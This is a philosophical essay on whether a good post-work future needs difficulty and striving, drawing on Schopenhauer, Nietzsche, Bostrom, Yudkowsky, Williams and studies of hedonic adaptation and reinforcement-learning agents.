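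This rests on Schopenhauer's claim that we feel a want directly, while satisfaction is only the end of that want. In a later passage that Dunkle quotes, Schopenhauer compares us to a brook, which makes no eddy until it meets an obstacle. He means that we notice things mainly when they go against our will.

If Schopenhauer was right, having something to strive for wouldn't make a future good, because people with unfinished projects would be in pain and people without them would be bored. So he is close to accepting the whole argument from striving, including its bleak conclusion that no future is good.

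Schopenhauer's argument can be challenged at several points. Some pleasures don't end a want at all. Plato gave the example of smells, and a person can enjoy the scent of a rose without having felt any lack of roses. Effort need not hurt either. Dunkle observes that the strain of writing is very unlike a headache, and that we wouldn't expect an artist to regret an ambitious work because it was hard. Landau writes in *The Paradox of the End* that people often feel happier as they approach a goal and then feel empty once they attain it. The emptiness resembles Schopenhauer's boredom, but the happiness comes while they still want the goal, which is when he says they should be suffering.

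Friedrich Nietzsche made this enjoyment of the approach central. Bernard Reginster, in *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), reads Nietzsche's "will to power" as a will to overcome resistance. On this reading, a climber wants to reach the summit and also wants to meet resistance on the way. She needs the first desire to have the second satisfied, because a mountain offers no resistance to someone who would be just as happy to stay at home. Once she reaches the summit, the resistance is gone, and if she wants more to overcome, she has to find another mountain.

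Schopenhauer took this restlessness as proof that desire is futile. On Reginster's reading, Nietzsche sees it as part of getting what one wills, because one wills overcoming resistance, not the rest afterwards. Reginster also argues that people can be bored even when they have everything they want in the ordinary sense, because they also want to have something to want.

This is the strongest version of premise 1 that these writers offer, because it makes resistance part of what people want. It is doubtful as a description of everyone, since Epicurus and his friends seem to have lived well without resistance. People can also want things that aren't good. Illness offers resistance too, and in a passage of *Beyond Good and Evil* that Dunkle quotes, Nietzsche says he would rather have suffering greater than it has ever been. Few people would accept that on behalf of a sick child. The view is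 much more attractive when the person facing the resistance has chosen it, as the climber has, and it harms nobody else.

### Whether the effort has to make a difference

A climber who overcomes resistance on a mountain that nobody needs her to climb meets Nietzsche's and Bradford's standards, but not the standard of people who think a meaningful life has to do some good in the world. Thaddeus Metz, for example, thinks a person must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. According to Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom accepts that people in a solved world couldn't meet this requirement if machines made all their efforts redundant. But he thinks they could still orient themselves towards the good by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good things around them, and that they would have better opportunities for this than we have. He asks why that shouldn't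 be enough for a meaningful life.

Hammerton finds this effective as an exploration but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory against its rivals. The theory seems to work for some cases and not for others. A mother's love for her grown-up son could surely still be part of a meaningful life, even when there is nothing useful left for her to do for him. But if a man warmly appreciates kindness and never helps anyone, though people near him need help, his appreciation looks like an evasion. The difference is that he could help and she can't, so love and appreciation may be enough only where there is nothing more a person could do.

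Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, explains why many people would still feel the loss. He argues that achievements matter especially to a person's well-being when they make the world better than it would otherwise have been. He calls such achievements contributions. In his example, the gods let Sisyphus's boulder stay at the top of the hill, where it will help to build a temple. Then they send Heracles, who could easily push it up himself. Sisyphus may go on pushing, but his labour no longer makes a difference.

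In another of Dietz's examples, a woman who has built up a successful yogurt brand wakes one night and thinks that without her everyone would just be eating some other yogurt. Dietz finds her doubt perfectly sensible, even if she had never before cared about making a contribution. Readers who think that well-being depends on what a person cares about will find it less sensible. According to an Oxford University Press study guide that summarises his argument, the philosopher Richard Taylor thought that if Sisyphus had a deep though irrational desire to push rocks, we would have to call him happy. Taylor thought an objectively pointless life that interests the person living it is better than a life of meaningful tasks that bore her.

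In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, published in 2025 on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks what people would lose if machines took over discovery and work. He describes fits of dread at the prospect. As a child he admired the explorers who raced to the South Pole, and he came to believe that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. But nobody can discover what has already been found, so if machines found every truth first, nobody could live that kind of life again.

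Lederman now thinks that being first doesn't matter in itself. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would conclude that Fleming's life had gone worse, because he was still the one who relieved so much suffering on Earth. Lederman infers that discoveries matter for what they bring about.

The example shows only that Fleming didn't need to be the first in the universe to discover penicillin. In the story, he still discovers it for himself. If the alien had sent him the recipe, he could have saved just as many lives, but his own life would be missing something. The mathematician might feel that something was missing too if a machine had already proved her conjecture. She could work on it without looking up the proof, and her work would still be difficult and competent, but Dietz would say that she had contributed nothing.

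Work is harder for Lederman to dismiss, since he thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself. He grants that losing all such work would be a real loss, but he rejects the pessimist's claim that nothing could make up for it. He argues that most work is bad for the people who do it, and that it would be strangely narcissistic to regret the end of disease because one can no longer be a hero. People in a post-instrumental world would still have love, friendship, new art and travel. They could also take on projects that met no need, and they would still have to shape their own characters, which no machine could do for them.

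He compares his remaining sadness to grief over the fading dialects of Val Camonica, an Italian alpine valley where his wife's family lives. The dialects have separate words for chestnuts at every stage of preparation, and the young no longer speak them. People reasonably grieve for this, but even the old don't want to go back fifty years, to when they couldn't be sure of a meal. People can feel this kind of grief and still think the change was for the better.

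That comparison suggests that premise 1 is only partly right. If difficult, competent activity has some final value, people who lost all of it would lose something real. But their future might still be good, because a good future need not contain every good thing. To rule that out, one would have to show that nothing else could compensate for the loss. Neither Bradford nor Nozick claims this, and Bradford says that difficulty is not the most important value.

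Readers who replied to Lederman under the essay disagreed about whether other things could compensate. Jason Polak thought most people had no hope of finding meaning without objectives beyond games, and that only a sheltered academic could suppose otherwise. Lederman answered that academics may well be worse than other people at living for their hobbies, because they love their jobs. Hyman Rosen wrote that he had been retired for over four years and spent his time on films, video games, books and social media. He said he wasn't looking for meaning and was happy, although people had told him he wouldn't be.

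## What psychology shows about the need for difficulty, and whether it could be removed

Rosen says he is happy with nothing much to strive for, while Polak thinks most people couldn't be. Psychologists have evidence that bears on this disagreement, but it concerns two claims that people often confuse. One is that happiness needs contrast with something worse, so nobody can fully enjoy a meal without having known hunger. The other is that people need challenge, so even someone with plenty to eat will become miserable if she has nothing hard to do. A good future has to keep some hunger, or at least the memory of it, if happiness needs contrast, but learning the cello might be enough if people only need challenge.

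### Happiness as relief

In *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*, an essay published in the weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943), George Orwell gave a literary version of Mill's fear that pleasures would fade without privation. Orwell thought that people could not describe happiness, or perhaps even imagine it, "except in terms of contrast". His main example is the Cratchits, the poor family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. He says readers believe in the family's happiness at Christmas dinner because for once they have enough to eat. He doubted that anyone actually wanted to live in H. G. Wells's utopias, where people have enough to eat every day.

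He used the same idea to explain why people's pictures of paradise change. Overworked people imagined heaven as endless rest. Medieval songs about spring were joyful because spring brought fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork in smoky huts. He thought descriptions of eternal bliss always failed because endless bliss has nothing to contrast with.

Most of this is evidence about writing. A novelist has to make readers feel a character's happiness within a few pages, and relief from trouble is a quick way to do it. Thirty years of contented marriage give the novelist much less to work with, but that doesn't make the couple less happy.

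Orwell wanted a world in which Tiny Tim's tuberculous leg would be unthinkable, and he did not conclude that socialists should preserve some poverty. He said the real aim of socialism was brotherhood, with happiness perhaps as a by-product. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. The man is right to see the dentist, even though the relief will be shorter than he expects because he will have stopped noticing his teeth within a month.

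### Lottery winners

Psychologists call this kind of fading hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after circumstances change. The best-known study of it is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman. They compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. They expected winning to add less to happiness than most people suppose, because everyday pleasures would seem dull beside the thrill of winning and the winners would get used to the new pleasures money buys. The winners were no happier than the controls, and they took less pleasure in everyday events.

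The accident victims rated their present happiness lower than the controls did, so the study does not show that paralysed people are as happy as lottery winners, though people often retell it that way. The comparison between winners and controls is also weak, because the samples were tiny and the researchers found their controls in the phone book.

A study from Sweden gives a much better test. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, analysed survey answers that 3,362 lottery players gave 5 to 22 years after the draws. They matched each big winner in a subscription lottery with non-winners of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets. They also compared scratch-card players who won prizes of different sizes under the same rules. Within each group, only chance decided who got more money. The researchers published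 their analysis plan before they saw any answers, and the invitation letter didn't mention lotteries.

For every $100,000 won, life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher, or about 0.07 points on the survey's scale from 0 to 10. The gain was small but showed no sign of fading more than a decade after the win. Most of it seemed to come from greater satisfaction with personal finances. The estimates for happiness and mental health were smaller, at 0.016 and 0.013 standard deviations, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

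Winners therefore judged their lives to be going better without clearly feeling better. This fits the 1978 study quite well. When Lindqvist and colleagues converted its result to the same units, they got 0.014 for happiness, almost the same as their own figure. But the older estimate is much less informative than this match suggests. The average winner in the 1978 study received about $1.2 million in 2011 money. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, such a winner could, within the margin of error, be anywhere from 0.4 standard deviations less happy than the controls to 0.7 happier.

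The Swedish results are evidence against complete adaptation in how people judge their lives, but they leave open whether people adapt completely in how they feel. Even complete adaptation wouldn't establish Orwell's claim. The Swedish players rated their happiness at about 7.1 out of 10 on average, so a person whose mood returns to its usual level will typically end up fairly happy without needing a spell of misery first.

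Neither study can show what life would be like for people who had never been short of money. All the winners had first lived without their prize, so they had the contrast Orwell described. A prize also makes a winner richer than she was and richer than her neighbours, and Lindqvist and colleagues can't tell which of these raised life satisfaction. If it was being richer than her neighbours, a future in which everyone became rich together might bring no such gain. Money also doesn't remove many of life's difficulties, since a winner can still fall ill or quarrel with her sister.

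### Why a learner might be hard to satisfy

People may adapt and compare because it once helped them to learn. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this idea with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Their programs, or agents, had to find food on a grid. The food was worth one point for each step an agent spent there, and most other squares were worth nothing. The researchers judged every agent by its total points, but let different agents learn from different signals, each a version of this formula:

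signal = *a* × *r* + *b* × (*r* − *Q*) + *c* × (*r* − *ρ*)

Here *r* is the number of points the agent has just earned, *Q* is its current estimate of what that move is worth, and *ρ* is a fixed aspiration level. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* determine how much each part counts. If only *a* is above zero, the agent learns from its points alone. A positive *b* lowers the signal when the agent earns less than it expected, and a positive *c* lowers it when the agent earns less than its aspiration level.

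On a grid of 49 squares, agents that learned from points alone earned an average of 1,322 points over 2,500 steps. Agents that learned only from the comparison with expectations earned 1,447, and those that learned only from the comparison with an aspiration level earned 2,097.

A smaller example with four squares in a row shows the advantage. The agent starts at one end and the food is at the other. With an aspiration level of 0.95, standing on an empty square gives the agent a signal of −0.95, so its estimate of that square's value falls below zero. Its estimates for squares it hasn't visited are still zero, so it moves on to one of those and soon reaches the food. An agent that learns from points alone gives an empty square the same value as one it has never tried, so it wanders at random until it finds the food.

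Comparison with expectations was more useful when the world changed. The researchers moved the food every 1,250 steps, and agents that learned from points alone tended to stay where it had been, averaging 840 points over 5,000 steps. Agents with an aspiration level averaged 2,669, and agents that also compared results with expectations averaged 2,846. This last group had never come to value the old food square very highly, so they abandoned it sooner.

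Dubey and colleagues treat the signal as the agent's momentary happiness, and acknowledge that this is simplistic. On that assumption, the agent that compares its points with its expectations gets small boosts in happiness when it first finds the food, then returns to a steady level. The agent with an aspiration level is unhappy only at first, and its happiness rises once it has learned where the food is. The simulations therefore don't show that a good learner must stay dissatisfied for ever.

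The aspiration level also has to suit the environment. If it is below zero, even an empty square gives a positive signal, and the agent may never look for food. If it is too high, the agent learns to give everything a low rating. On a larger grid, agents sometimes began to avoid the food, because reaching it sent them back to squares they had come to rate very low. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life improved its performance considerably.

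Advanced Science News' *Always wanting more makes humans better learners* notes that the researchers did not assess boredom or anxiety, and that nobody knows whether the findings apply to real life. Even if they do, the findings explain why people might have become hard to satisfy, but they don't give people a reason to stay that way. An aspiration level was useful because the agent had to find its own food. It would be much less useful to someone who could rely on machines to provide food.

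### Whether people need something hard to do

Someone who wins a lottery may still have just as much to do. Earlier research found that Swedish winners reduced their work only modestly. The size of the prizes explains this more simply than the idea that winners valued their work. Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that a prize of $100,000 spread over 20 years provides about $6,000 a year, so few winners could have afforded to stop working.

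Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang tested the dislike of idleness more directly in 2010. Students who had to wait between two questionnaires could hand in the first one nearby and sit, or walk to a more distant place and back. They got a piece of chocolate at either place. Most students stayed nearby when both places offered the same kind, but most walked when the kinds differed, though the chocolates were about equally appealing. Busy people felt happier than idle people, even when the experimenters had given them no choice.

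The waits were short, and the alternative to walking was to do nothing. Walking across a campus isn't difficult either, so the result supports a need for activity more than a need for challenge. The students wanted a reason to be busy but accepted a very poor one. If people in a post-instrumental world were equally easy to persuade, they might not need anyone to depend on their efforts.

A 2018 review by Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola on what they call the effort paradox provides better evidence about difficulty. People and other animals usually take the easier of two ways to the same reward. Yet people often value something more because they worked for it, as when they overrate furniture they assembled themselves, and some choose activities such as mountaineering partly because they are hard. One possible explanation is that people learn to find effort rewarding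 in itself because it has so often come before a reward.

If that explanation is right, the liking for effort might disappear in a world where good things came without it, since children there would have fewer chances to learn to like it. The studies in the review can't show whether those children would miss anything, because everyone studied grew up in a world where many good things take work.

In 2014, Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener used the Gallup World Poll, which covered more than a hundred nations, and found that people in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in the poorer countries were also more religious, and this seemed to account for much of the difference. They may find purpose in their faith and their children, and none in hardship itself. A comparison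 between countries can't separate these possible sources of meaning, and it can't show that making a rich country poorer would make anyone's life more meaningful.

In a study published in 2018, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues asked people in many countries how much happiness, health, freedom and other goods they would ideally have if they could choose any amount. On average they chose levels well short of the maximum, and people in East Asian countries tended to choose less than people elsewhere. This counts against the idea that everyone wants a future with as much of every good thing as possible.

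Choosing less than the maximum doesn't show that people want difficulty. Someone who asks for 80% of perfect health probably doesn't want to be ill. She may think that asking for everything is greedy, or she may be unable to picture perfect health and pick a number that sounds high. Some people may also suspect that unlimited freedom or pleasure would have bad side effects. If a future world removed those side effects, these people might choose more.

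The evidence that people need activity is reasonably good, at least over short periods, and many people enjoy a challenge. The evidence that happiness needs something worse to contrast with is much weaker. No study of people alive today can show that either need would persist in people who had grown up without hardship, or in people with altered brains.

### Gradients of well-being

The philosopher David Pearce thinks biotechnology should alter human motivation. In a passage of *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Serious Stories*, Pearce predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering in all sentient life. He argues that pain and malaise evolved because they served our genes, and that people will replace them with a motivational system based on "heritable gradients of bliss".

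Pearce's word "gradients" means that people would always feel good, but better at some times than at others. A violinist with such a system would feel wonderful when she played a phrase badly and even better when she played it well, and the difference would give her a reason to practise. If she touched a hot stove, her well-being would have to drop far and fast enough for her to pull her hand away, though she would never feel bad. If such a system worked, she could still strive, and Schopenhauer would have been wrong that wanting has to hurt.

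Without pain, the lowest level of bliss might start to feel like pain. *Serious Stories* asks whether someone who had never suffered anything worse than a speck of dust in the eye would find that speck as bad as torture. Yudkowsky guesses that engineers could prevent this. He notes that adding the same amount to the value of every outcome would not change an ideal decision-maker's choices, which depend only on the differences in value between outcomes.

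For example, the agent on the grid with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets −0.95 for an empty square and 0.05 for the food. Adding 0.95 to both signals makes them 0 and 1. The agent will still learn in exactly the same way as long as its starting estimates are also raised, by 0.95 / (1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the factor by which it discounts each later step. With a *γ* of 0.99, every estimate has to start at 95 instead of 0.

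The two changes cancel out because of how the agent learns. At each step, it adds its signal to the discounted estimate for its next move, subtracts its estimate for the move it has just made, and uses the result as its correction. The new version adds 0.95 to the signal and 0.99 × 95 to the next estimate, then subtracts an extra 95, which leaves the correction unchanged. Larger matching additions would make every signal positive and still cancel out. In this simple setting, an agent can learn as well from signals that are all positive as from a mix of positive and negative ones, provided its initial estimates are high enough.

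Unfortunately for Pearce, the new agent's disappointments would also be unchanged, because an empty square would lower its estimate by just as much as before. The new agent is much happier than the old one if happiness depends on the signal itself, as Dubey and colleagues assume, but no happier if happiness depends on whether things go better or worse than expected. Human happiness may well depend on both, and we can't tell from the simulations how much each matters.

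Yudkowsky points out that the human brain also differs from these agents in having separate circuits for positive and negative feedback. This may make Pearce's proposal easier, since it might be possible to alter one without the other. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and Yudkowsky says he has never heard of them coming to find too little pleasure intolerable. But they have to check themselves often for cuts and burns, so any replacement for pain would have to warn people of injury. They can also still feel lonely or afraid, so they test only part of Pearce's proposal.

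### Which pains to keep

Yudkowsky thinks Pearce is very probably right that the project is feasible, but he is less sure that people should want it. As an alternative, *Serious Stories* describes "the path of courage", which would remove the pain that destroys people and keep some of the rest. There would be "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". Starvation would go, and so would the daily exhaustion that drives some people to think of suicide. A person would still feel pain if she put her finger, or a friend's, in a fire. Yudkowsky would also make people stronger, so they had less reason to fear the remaining pain.

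He came to the subject through fiction, as Orwell did. Books on how to write told him that stories are about people's pain, and he noticed that a story in which everything goes right is excruciating to read. He wondered whether living in such a world would be just as bad. He considers whether such stories lack striving rather than pain, and says this might be tested. A writer could write about two friends who spend a summer building a boat and have trouble getting the hull to float. If readers enjoyed the story even though nobody was badly hurt, that would be some evidence that striving was what the other stories lacked.

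Yudkowsky has another explanation for why tragedy is so admired. As people are now, it is far easier to cause them intense pain than equally intense pleasure, so a writer who wants to move readers will find pain more effective. If that is why the great stories are sad, it would be a reason to make people capable of greater pleasure rather than to keep them in pain.

He is cautious mainly because he doesn't know how much of human nature people can delete before the rest collapses into something simpler, such as a creature that only maximises pleasure. He admits that this may be ordinary fear of the unfamiliar. A child who had never known cancer or slavery wouldn't feel that the world had already changed enough, and might see heartbreak as the next thing to get rid of. He ends unsure whether there is any point in delaying that last step.

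Some of his examples of pain worth keeping would be easier to replace than others. Someone with a broken leg learns from the pain that she should rest it, and she would lose little if she learned this from a painless signal instead. Grief and remorse are harder to replace. If a man felt only slightly less blissful after his brother died, his friends might reasonably wonder how much he had loved his brother. Someone who hurts a friend and feels fine about it seems not to have understood what she did.

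The best case for keeping some pain is that love is worth the grief it brings. This has little to do with difficulty, since grief and striving can each occur without the other. Someone who wants to keep grief for this reason may have to reject premise 4, if grief is a deficiency, but she needn't claim that people must suffer to have something to do.

### Boredom

Adaptation looks like a better candidate for removal than grief. *Serious Stories* asks whether people could change themselves so that each new roast goose was as delightful as the last. Yudkowsky guesses that they could, but says this comes "perilously close to deleting Boredom", which he regards as indispensable.

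He defends it in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he says he would put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of human qualities. He thinks the future would lose most of its expected value if any one of them were missing. He uses "boredom" to mean something like a preference for a steady supply of new things to learn. He doesn't think it should apply to everything. People don't need to get bored with breathing, and a scientist shouldn't get bored with changing her beliefs to fit the evidence. He wants novelty in activities between these extremes, such as working on scientific problems.

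Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being need not want novelty, even though exploring is a good way to find out what works. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would search for better ways to make them for as long as the search was worthwhile, then use the best method it had found over and over. Humans may have evolved boredom because exploring was useful, but they now want new things for their own sake. Aliens without this preference might spend eternity playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever made. In a later essay, *Value is Fragile*, he similarly describes a mind that has almost all human values except boredom and replays a single perfect experience until the end of time.

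The agents on the grid behave more like the paperclip maker than like people. Their aspiration level makes them try new squares until they find the food, and then they stay there if the rules allow it, without ever tiring of it. Their dissatisfaction is useful because it helps them find food, so it doesn't give a reason to keep boredom once the search is over. Anyone who wants to keep boredom after that has to say, as Yudkowsky does, that variety is good in itself.

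Not everyone shares Yudkowsky's standard of variety. The first commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* said that plenty of people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year, and asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. Another said that some people still enjoy the racing game *Mario Kart* after playing it thousands of times. A third replied that such lives probably vary more than they seem to from a distance, and that people would find real repetition unbearable. This seems right for most people, since no two races against friends are the same. But it also suggests that many people need much less novelty than Yudkowsky does.

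The word "boredom" also covers several things that engineers might be able to separate: pleasure fading with repetition, wanting something new, and feeling wretched because there is nothing interesting to do. Yudkowsky himself observes that someone could enjoy an old solution as much as ever and still want to look for a better one. Pearce's gradients would let people keep that curiosity without the wretchedness, if new things felt better than familiar ones.

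She would have kept a desire for variety, which isn't the same as a need for difficulty. A traveller can see a new city every week without much effort. Yudkowsky also wants people to gain new insights, which usually take work. They might take very little if an AI could put knowledge directly into someone's brain, as Bostrom imagines. A person can value variety without having calculated how long the supply of new things would last.

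Suppose instead that engineers removed the desire for variety and the desire for challenge together. The woman counting sand could then be perfectly happy on her beach, and so could everyone else. Nobody could then defend premise 1 by saying that people become miserable without something to strive for. Most people would probably still think that something had gone badly wrong, but they couldn't explain it by the woman's misery. They would have to say, with Bradford or Yudkowsky, that she had lost something worth having, along with the ability to miss it.

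## Whether there is enough to strive for without leaving harm in place

Most people would rather keep their desire for new things than lose it as the woman on the beach did. Nobody is badly off because they have yet to learn a sonata or prove a conjecture. If harmless projects like these never ran out, people could keep striving even if disease and poverty were gone. How long the supply would last depends partly on whether people need new things to do or need their lives to keep getting better.

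### How long life could keep getting better

In his 2009 essay *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky asks whether people could avoid hedonic adaptation by improving their lives too quickly to get used to any one level. He starts with a deliberately silly example. Suppose an orgasm releases a microgram of neurotransmitters, which are about as dense as water, and a more intense one needs proportionally more. At about 10^47 times the usual amount, the chemicals would weigh as much as a hundred million suns and collapse into a black hole. If the intensity rose by 10% every year, a person would reach that point in under 1,200 years.

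After *n* years of 10% growth, the pleasure is 1.1^*n* times what it was at the start. To find the year in which it reaches the limit, divide the logarithm of the limit by the logarithm of 1.1:

*n* = log(10^47) / log(1.1) = 47 / 0.0414 ≈ 1,135 years

Yudkowsky then imagines a brain that records pleasure digitally, in a standard 64-bit format that can hold numbers up to about 10^308. This limit is vastly higher, but the same division gives 308 / 0.0414, or about 7,440 years, to reach it. The time depends on the number of zeros in the limit, so squaring the limit only doubles the time.

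Yudkowsky says he doesn't know what turns a pattern of bits into an experience, so a digital brain that switched to a format that holds larger numbers might not feel any better. He also considers that greater value might need a larger brain. If value grows with the cube of brain size and people demand 2% more of it each year, their brains must grow tenfold about every 350 years. They would use up the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe in about 28,000 years. Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had said that he knew of no law limiting the economic value of an atom.

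These limits seem close only because people in the examples demand growth of a fixed percentage every year. Yudkowsky gives some reasons why they might. According to Weber's law, people notice a change in a stimulus only when it is a certain fraction of the original, so the richer a life already is, the larger an improvement would have to be to be noticed. Bigger brains might also form bigger memories and need still more room to store them. But if people could be content with a fixed amount of growth each year, he thinks they might last until the end of the universe, at least in many versions of cosmology.

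Even the pessimistic figure does little to weaken premise 1, that a good future gives people something worth striving for. A person who had enjoyed 28,000 years of steady improvement would have had plenty to strive for. Yudkowsky hopes never to die, but he also asks whether achieving every goal he can now concretely imagine shouldn't be enough for him.

### Improvement without end

Slower growth can go on for ever and still stop mattering. Here is an invented example, which is not Yudkowsky's. Suppose that the quality of people's lives after *t* years, on a scale with a maximum of 10, is

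10 − 5 / (1 + *t*)

It starts at 5, reaches 7.5 after one year and 9 after four, and keeps rising forever without reaching 10. But suppose people notice an improvement only when it has added another full 0.1. They notice the step to 9.8 after 24 years and the step to 9.9 after 49. They never notice another, because all the later gains add up to less than 0.1.

If they could learn to notice steps of 0.01, the last noticeable step would come in year 499, so the problem would only be delayed. A gain can be worth having even if nobody notices it, as with a small reduction in the risk of a fatal accident. But this is much harder to believe of a life that is already at 9.9 and will never feel any different, and few people would work for decades for that kind of gain.

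People can strive without their lives getting better. A violinist whose life has stood at 9.9 for decades can take up a sonata she has never played. Learning it may leave her life no better than it was after she learned the previous one, but it gives her something to work for, and she can keep striving as long as there is another sonata worth learning.

Mill worried that music would run out. Seven notes can be arranged into about 80 million billion different tunes of twenty notes, before anyone varies the rhythm or adds harmony. But most of those tunes would be dull and many would sound nearly alike, so the number doesn't settle whether the violinist would run out of pieces that interest her.

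### Elina Makropulos

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that this interest would inevitably run out in an endless life. The paper is named after Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. Her father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tested an elixir of life on her. By the time of the play she is 342 and so bored that "singing and silence" are the same to her. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

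Williams explains her boredom by distinguishing conditional from categorical desires. A conditional desire is one that a person has on the assumption that she will go on living. Someone may want painkillers for as long as she is alive and still wish her life would end. A categorical desire gives a person a reason to stay alive, as the mathematician's wish to complete her proof does. Williams thinks that a person with a settled character can have only so many categorical desires, and that in an endless life she would eventually exhaust them. She could escape boredom by changing her character until new things appealed to her, but it is doubtful that she, as she is now, would have any reason to want that later life.

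In *Why Immortality is Not So Bad* (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures exhaust themselves but others are repeatable. According to a summary by Against Professional Philosophy (2020), he argued that there is no good reason to think repeatable pleasures must ever end, as long as people space them out rather than repeat them mechanically. *Immortality and Boredom* (Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer, 2014) quotes the writer Corliss Lamont, who gave the example of water, which he had been drinking for sixty-two years and still loved.

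Lamont's example is a good answer to Williams but does little to support premise 1. A man with a glass of water in front of him isn't striving when he drinks it. He also enjoys it partly because his thirst keeps coming back, which makes him a mild case of the man with the leaking jars. His thirst is harmless only because he can always get a drink.

Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer give more support to premise 1 when they discuss projects. They suspect that Williams's supporters picture possible projects as a library's fixed stock of books, which an immortal reader must eventually finish. But if she set out to read every interesting novel on a list, other people would write many more before she finished. They also think it implausible that three centuries would exhaust anybody's interests.

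Some of their examples are projects to remedy harms, which don't help someone who wants striving without harm. They point out that new viruses and bacteria keep emerging, so people may never run out of diseases to cure. They also say that if physicists found a complete theory of the universe, people could still apply it to pressing economic and health problems. With these projects removed, their list still includes writing novels, doing mathematics and making friends.

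The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that mathematics belongs there. Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer quote a passage in which he imagines someone who has done mathematics for a million years, meets a problem she hasn't solved before, and thinks, "so what?" They reply that it would be bizarre to say the same about friends, as if one had already got everything there was to get out of friendship. They are right about friends, because a new friend is a particular person and not another example of friendship, while a new equation may be much more like the last one. Connie Rosati, whom they also quote, thinks that whether people lose interest depends on temperament, since some find almost everything interesting and others tire easily. If so, Williams may have described a real danger for some people, but he hasn't shown that everyone faces it.

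The desire for knowledge might be especially hard to exhaust. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and asks whether she would ever learn everything or grow tired of learning. In a solved world, machines might make these discoveries first. Astral Codex Ten assumes they will have made all the worthwhile ones, except perhaps those that need a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. The scientist could still spend thousands of years trying to understand what the machines had found.

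An endless life might also weaken striving by removing its urgency. The philosopher Todd May argues that people now have to choose, for example between becoming a novelist or a philosopher, while immortals would always have time to try the other later. But someone with unlimited time could still fail, and so could still strive even if striving requires an end that a person could miss. The mathematician could work for ever and never find her proof. Some chances also pass, however long people live. A father who wants to teach his daughter to ride a bicycle while she is five has one year to do it.

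### Whether interest can run out

Bostrom is less confident than Fischer. According to Astral Codex Ten, he is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art. Running out of existing art would not be a problem, because machines could make more faster than anyone could get through it. If possible art did run short, he suggests that people could slightly change what interests them and learn to appreciate finer differences. He assumes that human nature would be fully malleable by then.

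Adjusting one's own interest, as Bostrom suggests, resembles what people already do when they train their ears. A violinist who learns to hear the difference between two performances that once sounded identical has discovered something about them, which she wouldn't do by altering her brain so that identical performances seemed fascinating. This kind of adjustment can sound like cheating because a person could also use it to become fascinated by counting sand. Bostrom's suggestion is attractive as long as there are real differences left to find, and nobody knows how many there are.

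Bostrom also doubts that a life gets worse when its rate of discovery slows. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he jokes that his lectures can't interest his students as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. Their minds now develop more slowly in percentage terms, but they work at a much higher level. Demanding 10% more every year would make all of adult life a disappointment after infancy, which is a good reason to doubt that standard.

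How interesting a life is also depends on what one compares it with. According to To Summarise's *New Book Summary* of *Deep Utopia*, one person can add almost nothing of interest to a whole civilisation, but this doesn't matter at smaller scales. A quartet someone writes for three friends may be the most interesting thing that happens to them all month, even if a billion people elsewhere are writing better ones.

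Bostrom thinks that even if growth stopped altogether, life could be like a "living kaleidoscope", which keeps forming new patterns under fixed rules. He adds that some pleasures barely depend on novelty, and that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be worth as much to her as one she drank a century earlier. Like Lamont's water, the tea is a reason to enjoy living that involves no striving. The kaleidoscope supports premise 1 more strongly if people have to work to make the patterns than if they only watch them.

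### What would stay scarce

Some things would stay scarce even if machines could make anything. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, discusses two, positional goods and control over other people. A positional good is one whose value depends on having more than others have, such as first place in a contest. He thinks Bostrom underestimates how far these limits would keep the world from being solved.

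Positional goods give people something to pursue without end. Bostrom's two billionaires could keep outbuilding each other's yachts forever, and he told Clearer Thinking that people have already spent much of their growing wealth on such contests. But one person can move up only if another moves down, so the contestants could all double their efforts and be no better off as a group. Losing a yacht record may do no harm, but losing is more serious if people near the bottom also lose the respect of their neighbours or a say in how they live.

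Other people's choices are a more promising source of things to strive for. A man who wants his brother to forgive him can't get a machine to do it for him, because forgiveness programmed into his brother wouldn't be what he wanted. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that a person can also have a real purpose because someone he cares about wants him to do something himself. The host, Spencer Greenberg, gave the example of a wedding speech. A couple who ask a friend for a speech may be disappointed if he lets an AI write it, even if the result is very good. The friend has to work at the speech and may write a poor one, but nobody has to be badly off for him to have that work.

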